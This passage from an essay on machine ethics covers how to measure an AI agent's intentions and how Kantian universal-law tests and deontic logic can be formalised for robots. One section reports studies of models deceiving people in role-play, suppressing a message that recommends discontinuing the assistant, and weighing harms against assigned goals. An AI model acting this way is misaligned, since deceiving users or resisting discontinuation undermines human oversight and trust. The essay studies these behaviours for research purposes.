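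Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a system must report intentions separately from utilities. They add that a person may value winning a million dollars very highly without intending to win it, because it is out of reach. This is a good argument against reading intentions off utilities alone, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also uses probabilities, and it uses the agent's own preferences instead of a moral score. (It does have trouble with lotteries. They concede that someone who buys a ticket hopes to win, and that "intends" is the wrong word.)

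The definition can distinguish the two cars. Suppose both cars assign a value of −100 to the person's death, while the first assigns −1 to the dog's death and the second assigns +1. The alternative is to steer at the person.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the dog | −1 | 1 |
| Steer at the person, who would survive anyway | 0 | 0 |
| Steer at the person, when the dog would die anyway | −101 | −99 |
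| Steer at the person, with both of these fixed | −1 | 1 |

For the first car, the person's survival is enough to make the alternative equally good, so that is all it intends. The second car would need the dog's death as well, so it intends both. The example shows that behaviour in one situation and a *moral* ranking of outcomes are not enough to identify what each car intends, but facts about what each car wants would be enough.

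The verdict on the second car is still odd. If the car is forbidden to hit the dog, it has no permissible option, since hitting the person is worse. Anyone riding in it would want it to hit the dog and then be retrained at the factory. One could reasonably say that the car's intention is a reason to distrust it, but not a reason for it to act differently. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formalisation of double effect does not allow for this distinction.

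### Measuring intention in trained systems

If a planner has an explicit goal, an inspector can look up its intention, but most trained systems store no such goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think nobody can verify a complete black box, since even asking it about its intentions works only if it answers honestly.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, they test for intention by changing the situation so that an outcome will happen anyway. If the system then acts differently, they infer that it intended the outcome. They proved that this test agrees with a definition of intention based on the agent's beliefs and utilities, provided that the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only for a strict gain. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

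Ward and colleagues also corrected Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step by counting only outcomes that the agent believes its choice affects. For example, a video recommender might do best when the user falls asleep with the app running, even though it cannot influence whether that happens. Under the older definition, the recommender intends the viewing that happens during sleep, because that is the result it ranks highest, but not the viewing that its recommendations cause.

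The test has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had been trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin, or at least getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

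They also tested GPT-4, then a leading language model. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about, or made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. A change meant only to guarantee an outcome can therefore also change a model's beliefs or preferences.

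*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the test from single conversations to multiple-choice benchmarks. A model showed an intention to help if it chose a helpful answer, such as suggesting a painkiller, and switched to another helpful answer when told that the user had already taken one. Larger and fine-tuned models scored higher, and the best came close to a perfect score. None consistently showed an intention to pursue unethical means, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get the superior's job. However, GPT-4 wrote the questions, and multiple-choice answers are a narrow sample of behaviour.

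Two Llama chat models usually chose the unethical option even when the goal did not require it. Because they did not adapt their choice to what the goal required, the test does not count them as intending the unethical means. The test would therefore find no bad intention in a model that spreads rumours for no reason. That model still breaks a duty not to spread rumours, so a system that checks intentions also has to check acts.

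*Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, infers an agent's intentions from a record of what it did. Its method generates similar scenarios until the evidence for or against an intention is strong enough, or until it reaches a limit set by the user. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) measures an agent's intention to fulfil a desire by the probability that it will do so from its current state. This is easier to calculate, but someone has to list the desires first. If a side effect that always happens were on that list, it would score as highly as a goal, so the measure does not distinguish a terror bomber, who intends civilian deaths, from a tactical bomber, who only foresees them.

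An agent may also have no clear intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical would help to distinguish the two. Intention is harder to infer in role-play. When a prompt cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, with a security breach to hide, it told the "President" that all was well, in prose full of stage directions. It may have been writing fiction with no intention of deceiving anyone. A care robot built on such a model could tell Mr Smith something false in the same way, and he would be as deceived as if it had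 intended to deceive him.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tested whether language models misbehave less when misbehaviour would achieve nothing, as they should if they misbehave for the sake of the result. The study collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one, an assistant that picks out messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. Whether misbehaviour would work had only a small effect on how the models behaved. Instructions to pursue a goal, and conflicts between the model's goal and people's, had much larger effects. Järviniemi and colleagues read this as some evidence against strongly consequence-driven misbehaviour. But they did not know whether the models had noticed when the act would be useless, and they had made the goal conflicts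 much more obvious than the uselessness of the act.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tried to measure the preferences themselves. They asked an older open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harmful acts was more severe. From its answers, they scored each goal's importance and each harm's severity. They then made the model choose between doing a harm and losing a goal. A weighted sum of the two scores explained over half of the variation in choices they had excluded from the fitting.

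This pattern is evidence against the model having learned prohibitions. If a more important goal always makes the model more inclined towards harm, whatever the harm is, then the model is weighing the goal against the harm, which a threshold deontologist would allow only in dire cases. Their work also shows why a low rate of harm can mislead. A rate of 5% could mean that a model always makes a decision and refuses 95% of the time, or that it reaches a decision in only 5% of runs and chooses harm every time. In their more realistic simulations, the low rates came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision.

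### Can a machine act from duty?

Even if tests showed that a robot tells Mr Smith the truth because it has a rule against lying, it might still not be acting from duty in Kant's sense. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) describes rule-following machines as a "rather thin version" of deontology. They neither discover their rules nor obey them for the sake of the moral law; the designer does both. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that building Kantian machines conflicts with Kant's ethics, partly because a programmed machine lacks the freedom that Kant thought morality requires.

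Bench-Capon argues that we need machines that behave ethically now, and that we can leave out their motives and mental states. But the example of the two cars suggests that this omits too much, since anyone who accepts double effect needs to know what a machine intends.

A functional account of intention, as a middle way, defines an intention by its role in producing behaviour, without requiring the machine to feel or understand anything. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists such roles, following the philosopher Michael Bratman: an intention gives the agent a problem to solve, and the agent tracks whether its attempts succeed, but it need not intend every side effect it expects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a legal definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their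 act might cause it, and act because of that belief. A program trained by reward could arguably meet all three conditions without planning ahead, although the paper raises the question of whether this stretches the word "belief" too far.

One can give a functional account of acting from duty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program intends to save the two people because it believes that it ought to. To test whether a robot is honest from duty, an engineer could remove the rule against lying and see whether the robot still tells the truth. If it still does, but only because honest robots sell more bikes, the rule was not its reason for being honest. A Kantian can accept this result and still object that the robot did not give itself the rule.

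How much that objection matters depends on the duty. It matters little for duties to do or avoid particular acts, such as repaying a loan or not lying. Ross thought that such duties never require a motive, and even Kant distinguished doing what duty requires from doing it out of duty. The objection also doesn't undermine duties not to aim at certain things, such as a patient's death, because functional intention is enough for those, though it is difficult to measure reliably in practice.

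The objection is stronger for Kant's wide duties, which require an agent to adopt other people's happiness as an end. A robot can have Mr Smith's happiness as a standing goal, but a Kantian may say that its designer adopted the end and the robot merely serves it. The objection is strongest for moral worth. If an agent deserves moral credit for a good act only when it acts from duty, a programmed rule follower deserves none, and the credit for its honesty belongs to whoever gave it the rule. By the same reasoning, when the robot lies to sell a bike, Mr Smith's complaint is against the manufacturer. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise counts an outcome as intended if the developers built the algorithm as they did in order to cause it.

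## Testing an agent's reason for acting by universal law

The systems described so far all rely on somebody's judgement about what is good or bad, such as a value for lying or a set of verdicts from ethicists. Kant thought people could work out their duties without such a judgement. His Formula of Universal Law, the first version of the categorical imperative, requires people to act only on a maxim they can also will as a law for everyone. A program that applied this test would need the robot's act, its purpose and some facts about the world, but nobody would have to enter a judgement such as "lying is bad".

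*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) illustrates the test with a false promise. Karli wants money to travel, so she considers promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan, with no intention of doing so. Kant would have her imagine a world in which everyone who wants money to travel makes such a promise. The test is whether she can will that world and her own act together without contradiction, not whether she would enjoy living there.

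### Three readings of "contradiction"

On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the act would be inconceivable if everyone did it. If everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would die out, and nobody could make a false promise. But it is hard to rule out violence on this reading, because violence doesn't depend on any social practice. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Killing would still be possible even if every mother did this.

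On the teleological reading, a maxim fails if the universal law would conflict with purposes that rational agents have by nature. Murder, for instance, conflicts with the natural purpose of happiness. A programmer who adopted this reading would have to list people's natural purposes, and so would have to make the kind of judgement that the test was supposed to replace.

The philosophers Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone with that purpose did the same. Jan would not lend money on a promise that everybody breaks. The mother wants to sleep, so she must also want to be alive, but in a world where mothers kill noisy children, her own mother might have killed her. This reading suits a computer best because it turns a moral question into a causal one. Singh and Olson use it.

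The universal law test can also forbid harmless acts. Suppose Mr Smith's robot takes him to the swimming pool at seven in the morning to avoid the crowds. If everyone who wanted to avoid the crowds went at seven, the pool would be full then, so the maxim fails. A Kantian would probably reply that the robot's real maxim is to go whenever the pool is quiet. That may be right, but the verdict then depends on how someone words the maxim.

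### Powers's two worries

*Deontological Machine Ethics* (Powers, 2005) describes a program that checks a maxim for consistency and classifies the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers feared that the check might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. For example, "I will make a false promise to get money" contradicts itself only if we add the premise that people stop believing promises when everyone breaks them. Powers therefore considered adding further maxims and "buttressing" rules.

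Those additions cause their own problems. In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) illustrates this with Kant's argument that suicide out of self-love is wrong because the purpose of self-love is to further life. That claim holds in general but has exceptions, and even Kant might have allowed someone to die to save the people they love. In ordinary logic, a single exception refutes a general rule. Powers thought a Kantian machine might need non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new.

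*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers 2011, first published in 2006) compares three ways such a machine might work. It could deduce actions directly from facts, use commonsense rules that allow exceptions, or treat moral deliberation like revising a set of beliefs. Singh and Olson have since built versions closest to the first, and both had to supply background facts.

### Singh's theorem prover

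Singh wrote the test in about 100 lines of code for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can search for them. In this system, a maxim consists of a circumstance, an act and a goal. One example is "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". An agent who wills this maxim performs the act whenever the circumstance holds. The maxim is effective if the agent reaches the goal when willing it and doesn't reach the goal when not willing it. The test prohibits the maxim if it stops being effective when everyone wills it.

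Singh defines a lie as a statement the speaker knows to be false, made for a goal that requires somebody to believe it. The program is also given the fact that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. From these, Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited. A joke may use the same false words, but its goal does not require anyone to believe them, so the program permits it. By these definitions, the robot is lying if it tells Mr Smith about the junkyard so that he will believe it and exercise, but joking if it tells him the same story only to make him laugh. The program can distinguish the two without a stored value for lying or joking.

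Singh's second case is an old objection to Kant. Bill, who plans to murder Sara, knocks on the door and asks whether she is at home. Korsgaard argued that lying to Bill is permissible because he is deceiving the person who answers the door by hiding his plan. (If he announced it, Korsgaard thought the right response would be to refuse to answer.) Singh's program also permits the lie, but without using Korsgaard's argument. According to a comment in the code, the facts about trust are too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof doesn't use them.

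Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a system behaves as Kantians would expect, for example by prohibiting violence as well as lying. The underlying logic alone passes none of them, a 1976 formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and Singh's passes all eight. Because Singh used the tests while building the system, the full score is weak evidence that it would handle new cases well. One test requires that obligations never contradict each other, so the system cannot represent a genuine conflict between two duties.

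Singh's work showed that Kant's formula leads to inconsistency if it applies to maxims whose circumstance already contains the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Singh had not found this condition in the philosophical literature.

### Olson's operators

Singh's definition of effectiveness requires willing the maxim and reaching the goal to occur together, but it doesn't require one to cause the other. Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, which has four main expressions, represents causes explicitly.

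| Expression | Meaning | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| *Does*(*a*, *b*) | Agent *a* performs action *b*. | nothing further |
| *Causes*(act, *p*) | Doing or omitting the act makes *p* true. | If the agent does (or omits) it, *p* is true. |
| *Wills*(*a*, *p*) | Agent *a* is committed to making *p* true. | *a* does not will the opposite of *p*, wills everything that *p* implies, and is alive. |
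| *For*(act, *p*) | The agent acts, or omits to act, in order to achieve *p*. | The agent does so, wills *p*, and the act or omission causes *p*. |

The operators for permissible, impermissible and obligatory apply only to *For* expressions. The logic can therefore express that lying for a certain purpose is wrong, but not that lying itself is wrong.

*Wills* is broader than intention as double effect understands it. An agent wills everything that its aims imply, so a tactical bomber who wills to bomb a factory, knowing that this will kill civilians, also wills their deaths. To combine this logic with double effect, a designer would have to look at the purpose inside *For* instead.

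Olson writes Karli's maxim, *M*, as

*For*(*Does*(karli, falsePromise(jan)), *HasTravelMoney*(karli)).

To turn it into a law, the program replaces the names with variables. The agent, and anyone or anything named in the purpose, becomes "every". Anyone named only in the act becomes "some". The result, *UL*(*M*), is

∀*x* [*Wills*(*x*, *HasTravelMoney*(*x*)) → ∃*y* *Does*(*x*, falsePromise(*y*))],

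or "everyone who wills to have money to travel makes a false promise to somebody". The program then assumes that Karli wills this law and also wills to act on her maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible.

### The false promise, line by line

The proof uses three background facts:

- **B1.** Someone other than Karli wills to have money to travel.
- **B2.** Promising to repay gets a person travel money only if the lender believes the promise.
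- **B3.** Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

| Line | What the program infers | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise. | assumption |
| 2 | She wills that somebody makes a false promise. | line 1 and B1 |
| 3 | She wills that nobody believes promises to repay. | line 2 and B3 |
| 4 | She wills that promises to repay do not get anyone travel money. | line 3 and B2 |
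| 5 | She wills that her own false promise does not get her travel money. | special case of line 4 |
| 6 | She does not will that it gets her the money. | line 5; nobody wills opposites |
| 7 | She wills to make Jan a false promise in order to get the money. | assumption |
| 8 | She wills that her false promise gets her the money. | line 7; acting for a purpose implies causing it |
| 9 | Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. | |

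None of the three facts mentions right or wrong, which is the main attraction of the approach. But B3 is far too strong, because it implies that a single false promise, by anyone, destroys all trust in promises to repay. Karli's own promise in line 7 is false, so lines 3 to 6 follow directly from it. As Olson states the facts, the program would therefore reach the contradiction without the universal law in line 1.

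The remedy is to say that trust collapses when *most* borrowers lie. Karli's lie would then be harmless on its own, and only the universal law would produce the contradiction. Standard logic has symbols for "all" and "some" but not for "most". Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add symbols for "few" and "most".

### Murder and refusing to help

In Olson's second case, Karli plans to murder Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and keep it securely. The background facts are that murder achieves this only if nobody murders the murderer, and that somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, everyone who wants to get a job over a rival and keep it securely murders that rival, so somebody murders Karli. Murdering Jan would therefore not secure her the job, which contradicts her maxim. This time the universal law is essential to the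 proof.

The third maxim is never to help anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But nobody can stay alive without help from others, at least as an infant. Karli therefore wills a world in which she is not alive, although she must be alive to will anything.

Olson sorts duties by the kind of contradiction. In the first two cases, the act no longer achieves its purpose, which gives a strict duty never to act that way for that purpose. In the third, Karli's will conflicts with something she needs in order to will anything, which gives a wide duty to help some people sometimes. A list of action values cannot express a wide duty.

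The duty to help is nevertheless odd. Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose when omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible, so the formula that the program derives means that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure time*. Olson reads it simply as a duty to help, which is surely what Kant wanted, but the definition would have to drop or change the purpose to support that reading.

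Murder can also end up in the wrong category. Suppose Karli kills Jan out of hatred, and her only purpose is Jan's death. The murder would still achieve that purpose in a world where everyone killed the people they hated, at least if Karli struck first. The program could derive a contradiction by assuming that somebody also hates Karli enough to kill her, since she would then will a world in which she is dead. But under Olson's classification, that contradiction yields only a wide duty, which would require her to refrain from murder some of the time.

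### Judging the purpose with the act

Olson distinguishes this agent-centred approach, which evaluates an act together with its purpose, from action-centred systems, which evaluate the act alone. A company may cut its pollution out of duty or for good publicity, and an action-centred system evaluates both cases the same way. Such a system may also forbid surgery, because cutting people harms them, unless somebody adds an exception. Olson's test permits surgery without an exception, because the operations would still save lives if every surgeon cut into willing patients for that purpose.

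The word "willing" matters here, though. Cutting into an unwilling patient might save his life just as effectively, so the practical test gives no reason to ask for consent. In Olson's example, consent is part of the act's description.

The test would probably forbid both of the robot's lies to Mr Smith. If every care robot with a reluctant patient told the junkyard story, patients would stop believing it, so it would neither make them healthier nor sell bikes. The purpose matters more when the robot begs Frank to go for a walk. Frank would still get fitter if every care robot did this for its patient's fitness. But if everyone who wanted to burgle a house had a robot beg the owner to go out, owners would learn to lock up or stay in. A program with this information could forbid the begging when its purpose is burglary and permit it when its purpose is exercise, without an intention score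 for either.

### Leaving the facts to observation

Hooker and Kim proposed a related test in 2018. They treat an action as following from reasons, in the form "if these conditions hold, do this", and call the whole rule an action plan. The agent whose reasons count is the programmer, because they do not think machines are autonomous enough to have obligations. An action plan with conditions *C* and action *A* passes their generalisation principle if

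◇ₐ*P*(∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*)).

*P* means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent *a* can rationally believe that". To pass the test, the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still held. Suppose a shopper steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone stole for those reasons, shops would lock up their watches and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test.

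In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) use an ethical formula to derive a "test proposition" for each action plan, and observation or machine learning to establish whether that proposition is true. To judge the theft, a system might use shop owners' answers about how they would react to widespread stealing. To judge an ambulance that uses its siren on every trip, it might predict whether drivers would start to ignore sirens. People's behaviour and opinions count only as evidence about what would happen, not about what is right. Gathering background facts this way is more practical than writing them by hand, as Olson does, but Kim and colleagues only borrow logical notation and do not provide a proof system.

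They use two further principles. A plan must produce at least as much utility as any other ethical plan available, and it must not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. They apply the second to a driver who sees a pedestrian run into the road while another car follows close behind. Braking satisfies this principle because the driver can rationally believe that a rear-end crash might not happen, even if one is likely. Failing to brake violates it because the driver cannot believe that the pedestrian would be unharmed. The verdict seems right, but the same reasoning would permit braking even if it were almost certain to kill the people behind.

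McDonald finds the ban on interference too strict, since it would seem to forbid a party guest to take the last slice of brie if someone else was planning to eat it. He also points out that the generalisation principle does not capture Kant's duty to help. A world in which nobody helps anyone is possible, and Kant's objection was that nobody could rationally will it. Olson's logic can express that objection. Kim and colleagues' utility principle would often require people to help, but because helping does more good, not because refusing contradicts the agent's own will.

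### How narrowly may one describe a maxim?

Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". This maxim passes the test because few people have that name, so lenders would still trust borrowers even if every John Doe lied. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection, because anyone can tailor a maxim until it fits the test. A poor description can also make an innocent act fail. Critics of Kant have worried that the test forbids a man from marrying another man, because if all men did so, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians reply that his maxim is really to marry someone out of love, which everyone can follow.

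Singh suggests that a person's name is not a morally relevant circumstance, but leaves how to identify the relevant ones to future work. Hooker and Kim's rule is that an action plan must be as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning. They imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren because heavy traffic is making him late for a meeting with his boss. That situation is rare, so the plan as stated would pass the test. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children, his real reason is that he needs to be on time. If every ambulance driver acted on that reason, the city would soon crack down.

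This makes the right description of an agent's reason partly a matter of fact, which helps with machines because an engineer can change one detail, such as the borrower's name, and see whether the robot still lies. If the robot lies only when the borrower is called John Doe, one can ask the programmer why. A programmer who added the name just to pass the universal law test was acting on a more general reason.

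Olson avoids the problem of tailored circumstances by leaving circumstances out of maxims. A maxim cannot include "when my name is John Doe" or "when the traffic is heavy", and the step to a universal law removes the names of individuals. But people can also tailor purposes. Suppose Karli wants the money to travel to a total eclipse. Few people share that purpose, so even if they all made false promises, most borrowers would still be honest. Olson's proof rules this out by assuming that somebody else always shares the agent's purpose and that one false promise destroys trust. Once the logic can express "most", as it should, Karli's false promise could pass the test.

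Redescribing an act can also change whether its maxim passes the test. Olson points out that someone could truthfully describe Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, and that the maxim might then be permissible. The logic takes properly described maxims as input, and Olson concedes that producing them probably still requires some moral intuition.

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, proposes that language models could supply this judgement. The philosopher Barbara Herman argued that people learn from their upbringing which features of a situation need moral attention, and Sanwoolu thinks a model's training could play a similar role. As an illustration, Sanwoolu told Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for his maxim. Gemini's first answer was that Harry was willing to waste energy, a maxim it classed as failing. When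 asked for alternatives, it gave two. The first was that Harry used whatever appliances he had, which it rated as likely to fail too. The second was that he could not afford a better oven, which it called "trickier".

All three maxims fit what Harry did, and the story does not show which one he acted on. A language model can evidently produce plausible descriptions, but identifying a robot's actual maxim still requires a record of its goals or a test of how it behaves when the details change. A model that learned what is morally relevant from human writing would also bring back the reliance on human intuition that Hooker and Kim wanted to avoid.

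### What conditional duties lose

Leaving circumstances out of a maxim makes it hard to express conditional duties. Suppose Karli has borrowed fifty euros from Jan and decides not to repay her, to have money to travel. Without circumstances, Karli's maxim is "I will not pay Jan fifty euros, in order to have money to travel". Someone who never borrowed anything can have the same maxim. Olson's method turns it into the law that everyone who wants travel money leaves somebody unpaid, which is already true of practically everyone. The maxim therefore passes the test, and the program misses the duty to repay.

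The background facts can record that Karli is in debt, but the universal law still covers both borrowers and non-borrowers. A modeller could instead define a special act called "withhold repayment", which puts the circumstance into the name of the act. This is the same fix as splitting "pay fifty euros" into several actions with separate values, and it has the same drawback, because somebody has to decide in advance which circumstances need their own act.

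Singh's maxims and Hooker and Kim's action plans can state the condition directly. For example, if a patient would lose some privileges when the overseer is told he refused his medicine, Hooker and Kim's rule for notifying the overseer applies only if the patient has given informed consent. Sanwoolu discusses a promise, made under duress, to give someone $5,000. An agent can replace "always keep promises" with a maxim that allows breaking promises made under duress, and that maxim passes the test.

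But a bad maxim can pass the test even when its circumstance is genuine. Suppose Mr Smith develops severe memory loss, and the robot adopts the maxim "when a patient cannot remember earlier lies, lie to him to make him exercise". If every care robot did this, the lies would keep working, because these patients could never learn to distrust them. Hooker and Kim's demand for generality does not remove the condition, because the memory loss is the reason the lie works, not a detail added to pass the test. Olson's logic, which leaves out circumstances, would test the broader maxim of lying to patients to make them exercise, which fails once most patients realise they are being lied to. The same restriction that makes the logic miss the borrower's duty to repay would protect Mr Smith here.

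## Writing duties as logical rules

Olson's logic misses the borrower's duty to repay because its maxims leave out circumstances. A rule can include the circumstance, as in "anyone who has borrowed money ought to repay it." Deontic logic is the study of what follows from such rules. It adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic, so a program can derive what an agent ought to do from a list of norms and facts. Unlike Kant's test, it doesn't generate the norms, so somebody has to write them first.

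### What "ought" means in standard deontic logic

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951, and the system that grew out of his work is known as standard deontic logic. It needs only one new operator, usually obligation, because permission and prohibition can be defined from it.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O*p* | It ought to be that *p*. |
| F*p*, short for O¬*p* | It is forbidden that *p*. |
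| P*p*, short for ¬O¬*p* | It is permitted that *p*. |

The operators get their meaning from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For each world there are some ideal worlds, in which everyone does what they ought to. O*p* is true if *p* is true in all the ideal worlds, and P*p* is true if *p* is true in at least one of them.

Logicians treat necessity in a similar way, as truth in all possible worlds. But whatever is necessary is also true, and the same cannot hold for duties (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontic Logic*). *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) gives the example of a car that should stop at a stop sign. If a programmer wrote this as "necessarily, the car stops", the car could never break the rule. In deontic logic the actual world need not be ideal, so the car can run the sign and the norm still holds.

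Standard deontic logic adds three principles to ordinary logic:

- If logic alone proves *p*, then O*p*.
- If O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, then O*q*.
- If O*p*, then not O¬*p*.

The last of these, called axiom D, amounts to saying that there is always at least one ideal world.

This is already enough to express a duty that action values could not. The robot's promise to leave Mr Smith's front or back door unlocked becomes O(*front* ∨ *back*), where ∨ means "or". The formula is true if at least one of the doors is unlocked in each ideal world, and it doesn't require either door in particular to be unlocked.

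The same treatment of "or" leads to Ross's paradox, named after Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross). If the robot ought to post a letter, it posts the letter in every ideal world. It therefore posts the letter or burns it in every ideal world, so it ought to post it or burn it. A robot that burned the letter would meet this second obligation but break the first.

### A dilemma becomes a contradiction

Suppose the robot has promised Mr Smith's daughter that it will tell her whenever he falls, and has promised Mr Smith that it will not. Mr Smith then falls. Let *t* stand for "the robot tells her".

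1. O*t*, because of the promise to the daughter.
2. O¬*t*, because of the promise to Mr Smith.
3. Not O¬*t*, from line 1 and axiom D.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other.

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the program could prove that the robot ought to burn the house down. Deleting axiom D would not prevent this, because the daughter would still have to both hear and not hear about the fall in every ideal world. That is impossible, so there would be no ideal worlds. Every statement would then be vacuously true in all ideal worlds, and everything would be obligatory.

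One could reply that O should stand only for a final verdict, after someone has weighed the promises. W. D. Ross would say that only one of the two promises is then the robot's actual duty. This keeps the logic consistent, but someone has to do the weighing before applying the logic. If some dilemmas are real, so that the robot does wrong whichever promise it keeps, the logic cannot describe them.

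### Duties after a breach

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a less obvious problem in 1963. It concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once somebody has broken another obligation. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) gives a medical version, in which *s* means that the surgeon Jones performs a lifesaving operation and *t* means that he tells the patient he will perform it.

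| Line | Formula | In words | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*s* | Jones ought to operate. | premise |
| 2 | O(*s* → *t*) | It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient. | premise |
| 3 | ¬*s* → O¬*t* | If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. | premise |
| 4 | ¬*s* | He doesn't operate. | premise |
| 5 | O*t* | He ought to tell the patient. | lines 1 and 2 |
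| 6 | O¬*t* | He ought not to tell the patient. | lines 3 and 4 |
| 7 | | Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. | axiom D |

The situation itself is not contradictory. Jones has failed to do his duty, and the remaining question is what he should say to the patient.

The fault may lie in the translation, since lines 2 and 3 put the O in different places. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, compare three translations of a parallel example about theft and punishment. Applied to the surgeon, they look like this:

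| Position of O | Rule if he operates | Rule if he doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | O(*s* → *t*) | ¬*s* → O¬*t* | contradiction |
| Outside both rules | O(*s* → *t*) | O(¬*s* → ¬*t*) | The rule for not operating follows from O*s*. |
| Inside both rules | *s* → O*t* | ¬*s* → O¬*t* | The rule for operating follows from ¬*s*. |

When the O is outside the conditional, the duty to operate makes every rule that begins "if he doesn't operate" trivially true, because Jones operates in all the ideal worlds. One could therefore derive that it ought to be that if he doesn't operate, he robs the patient. When the O is inside, a similar problem arises because, in ordinary logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. So once Jones has failed to operate, "if he operates, he ought to keep quiet about it" is true.

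Furbach and colleagues prefer to put the O inside both rules, because the result is consistent and lets a program derive an actual duty from the facts. But in their theft example, the rules imply that a thief ought not to steal and ought to be punished for stealing, so in every ideal world somebody is punished for a theft they did not commit. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. Shea-Blymyer describes a milder case, in which you ought to help your friend and also apologise for not helping.

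According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, many similar logics also either produce a contradiction or make some of the four statements redundant. A care robot needs duties that apply after a duty has been broken. If it has lied to Mr Smith, it should then tell him the truth, and if a nurse forgets his medicine, it should not carry on as if she had remembered.

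### Conditional obligation

The usual repair is a two-place operator, O(*q*/*p*), which means that *q* ought to be the case given *p*. The logic ranks all worlds from better to worse instead of separating ideal worlds from the rest. O(*q*/*p*) is true if *q* holds in the best of the worlds where *p* holds.

Shea-Blymyer illustrates this with a rule for holiday cottages. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. If having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of any other colour 7, then the best option overall is no fence and the best option with a fence is a white one, so both norms hold without conflict. One could rank the surgeon's options, from best to worst, as operating and telling the patient, operating without telling the patient, doing neither, and telling the patient without operating.

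The borrower's duty works the same way. Among the worlds where the robot has borrowed fifty euros, the best are those in which it repays them. This implies nothing about a robot that never borrowed. If a modeller instead writes the duty with an ordinary arrow, both "if it borrowed, it ought to repay" and "if it borrowed, it ought not to repay" are true of every robot that never borrowed.

The drawback is that the program can no longer easily infer an actual duty from a conditional one. Given that Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. But if the program could derive an unconditional duty not to tell, it would contradict itself again, because he tells the patient in the best worlds overall. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, point to this step as a weakness of logics that rely on rankings.

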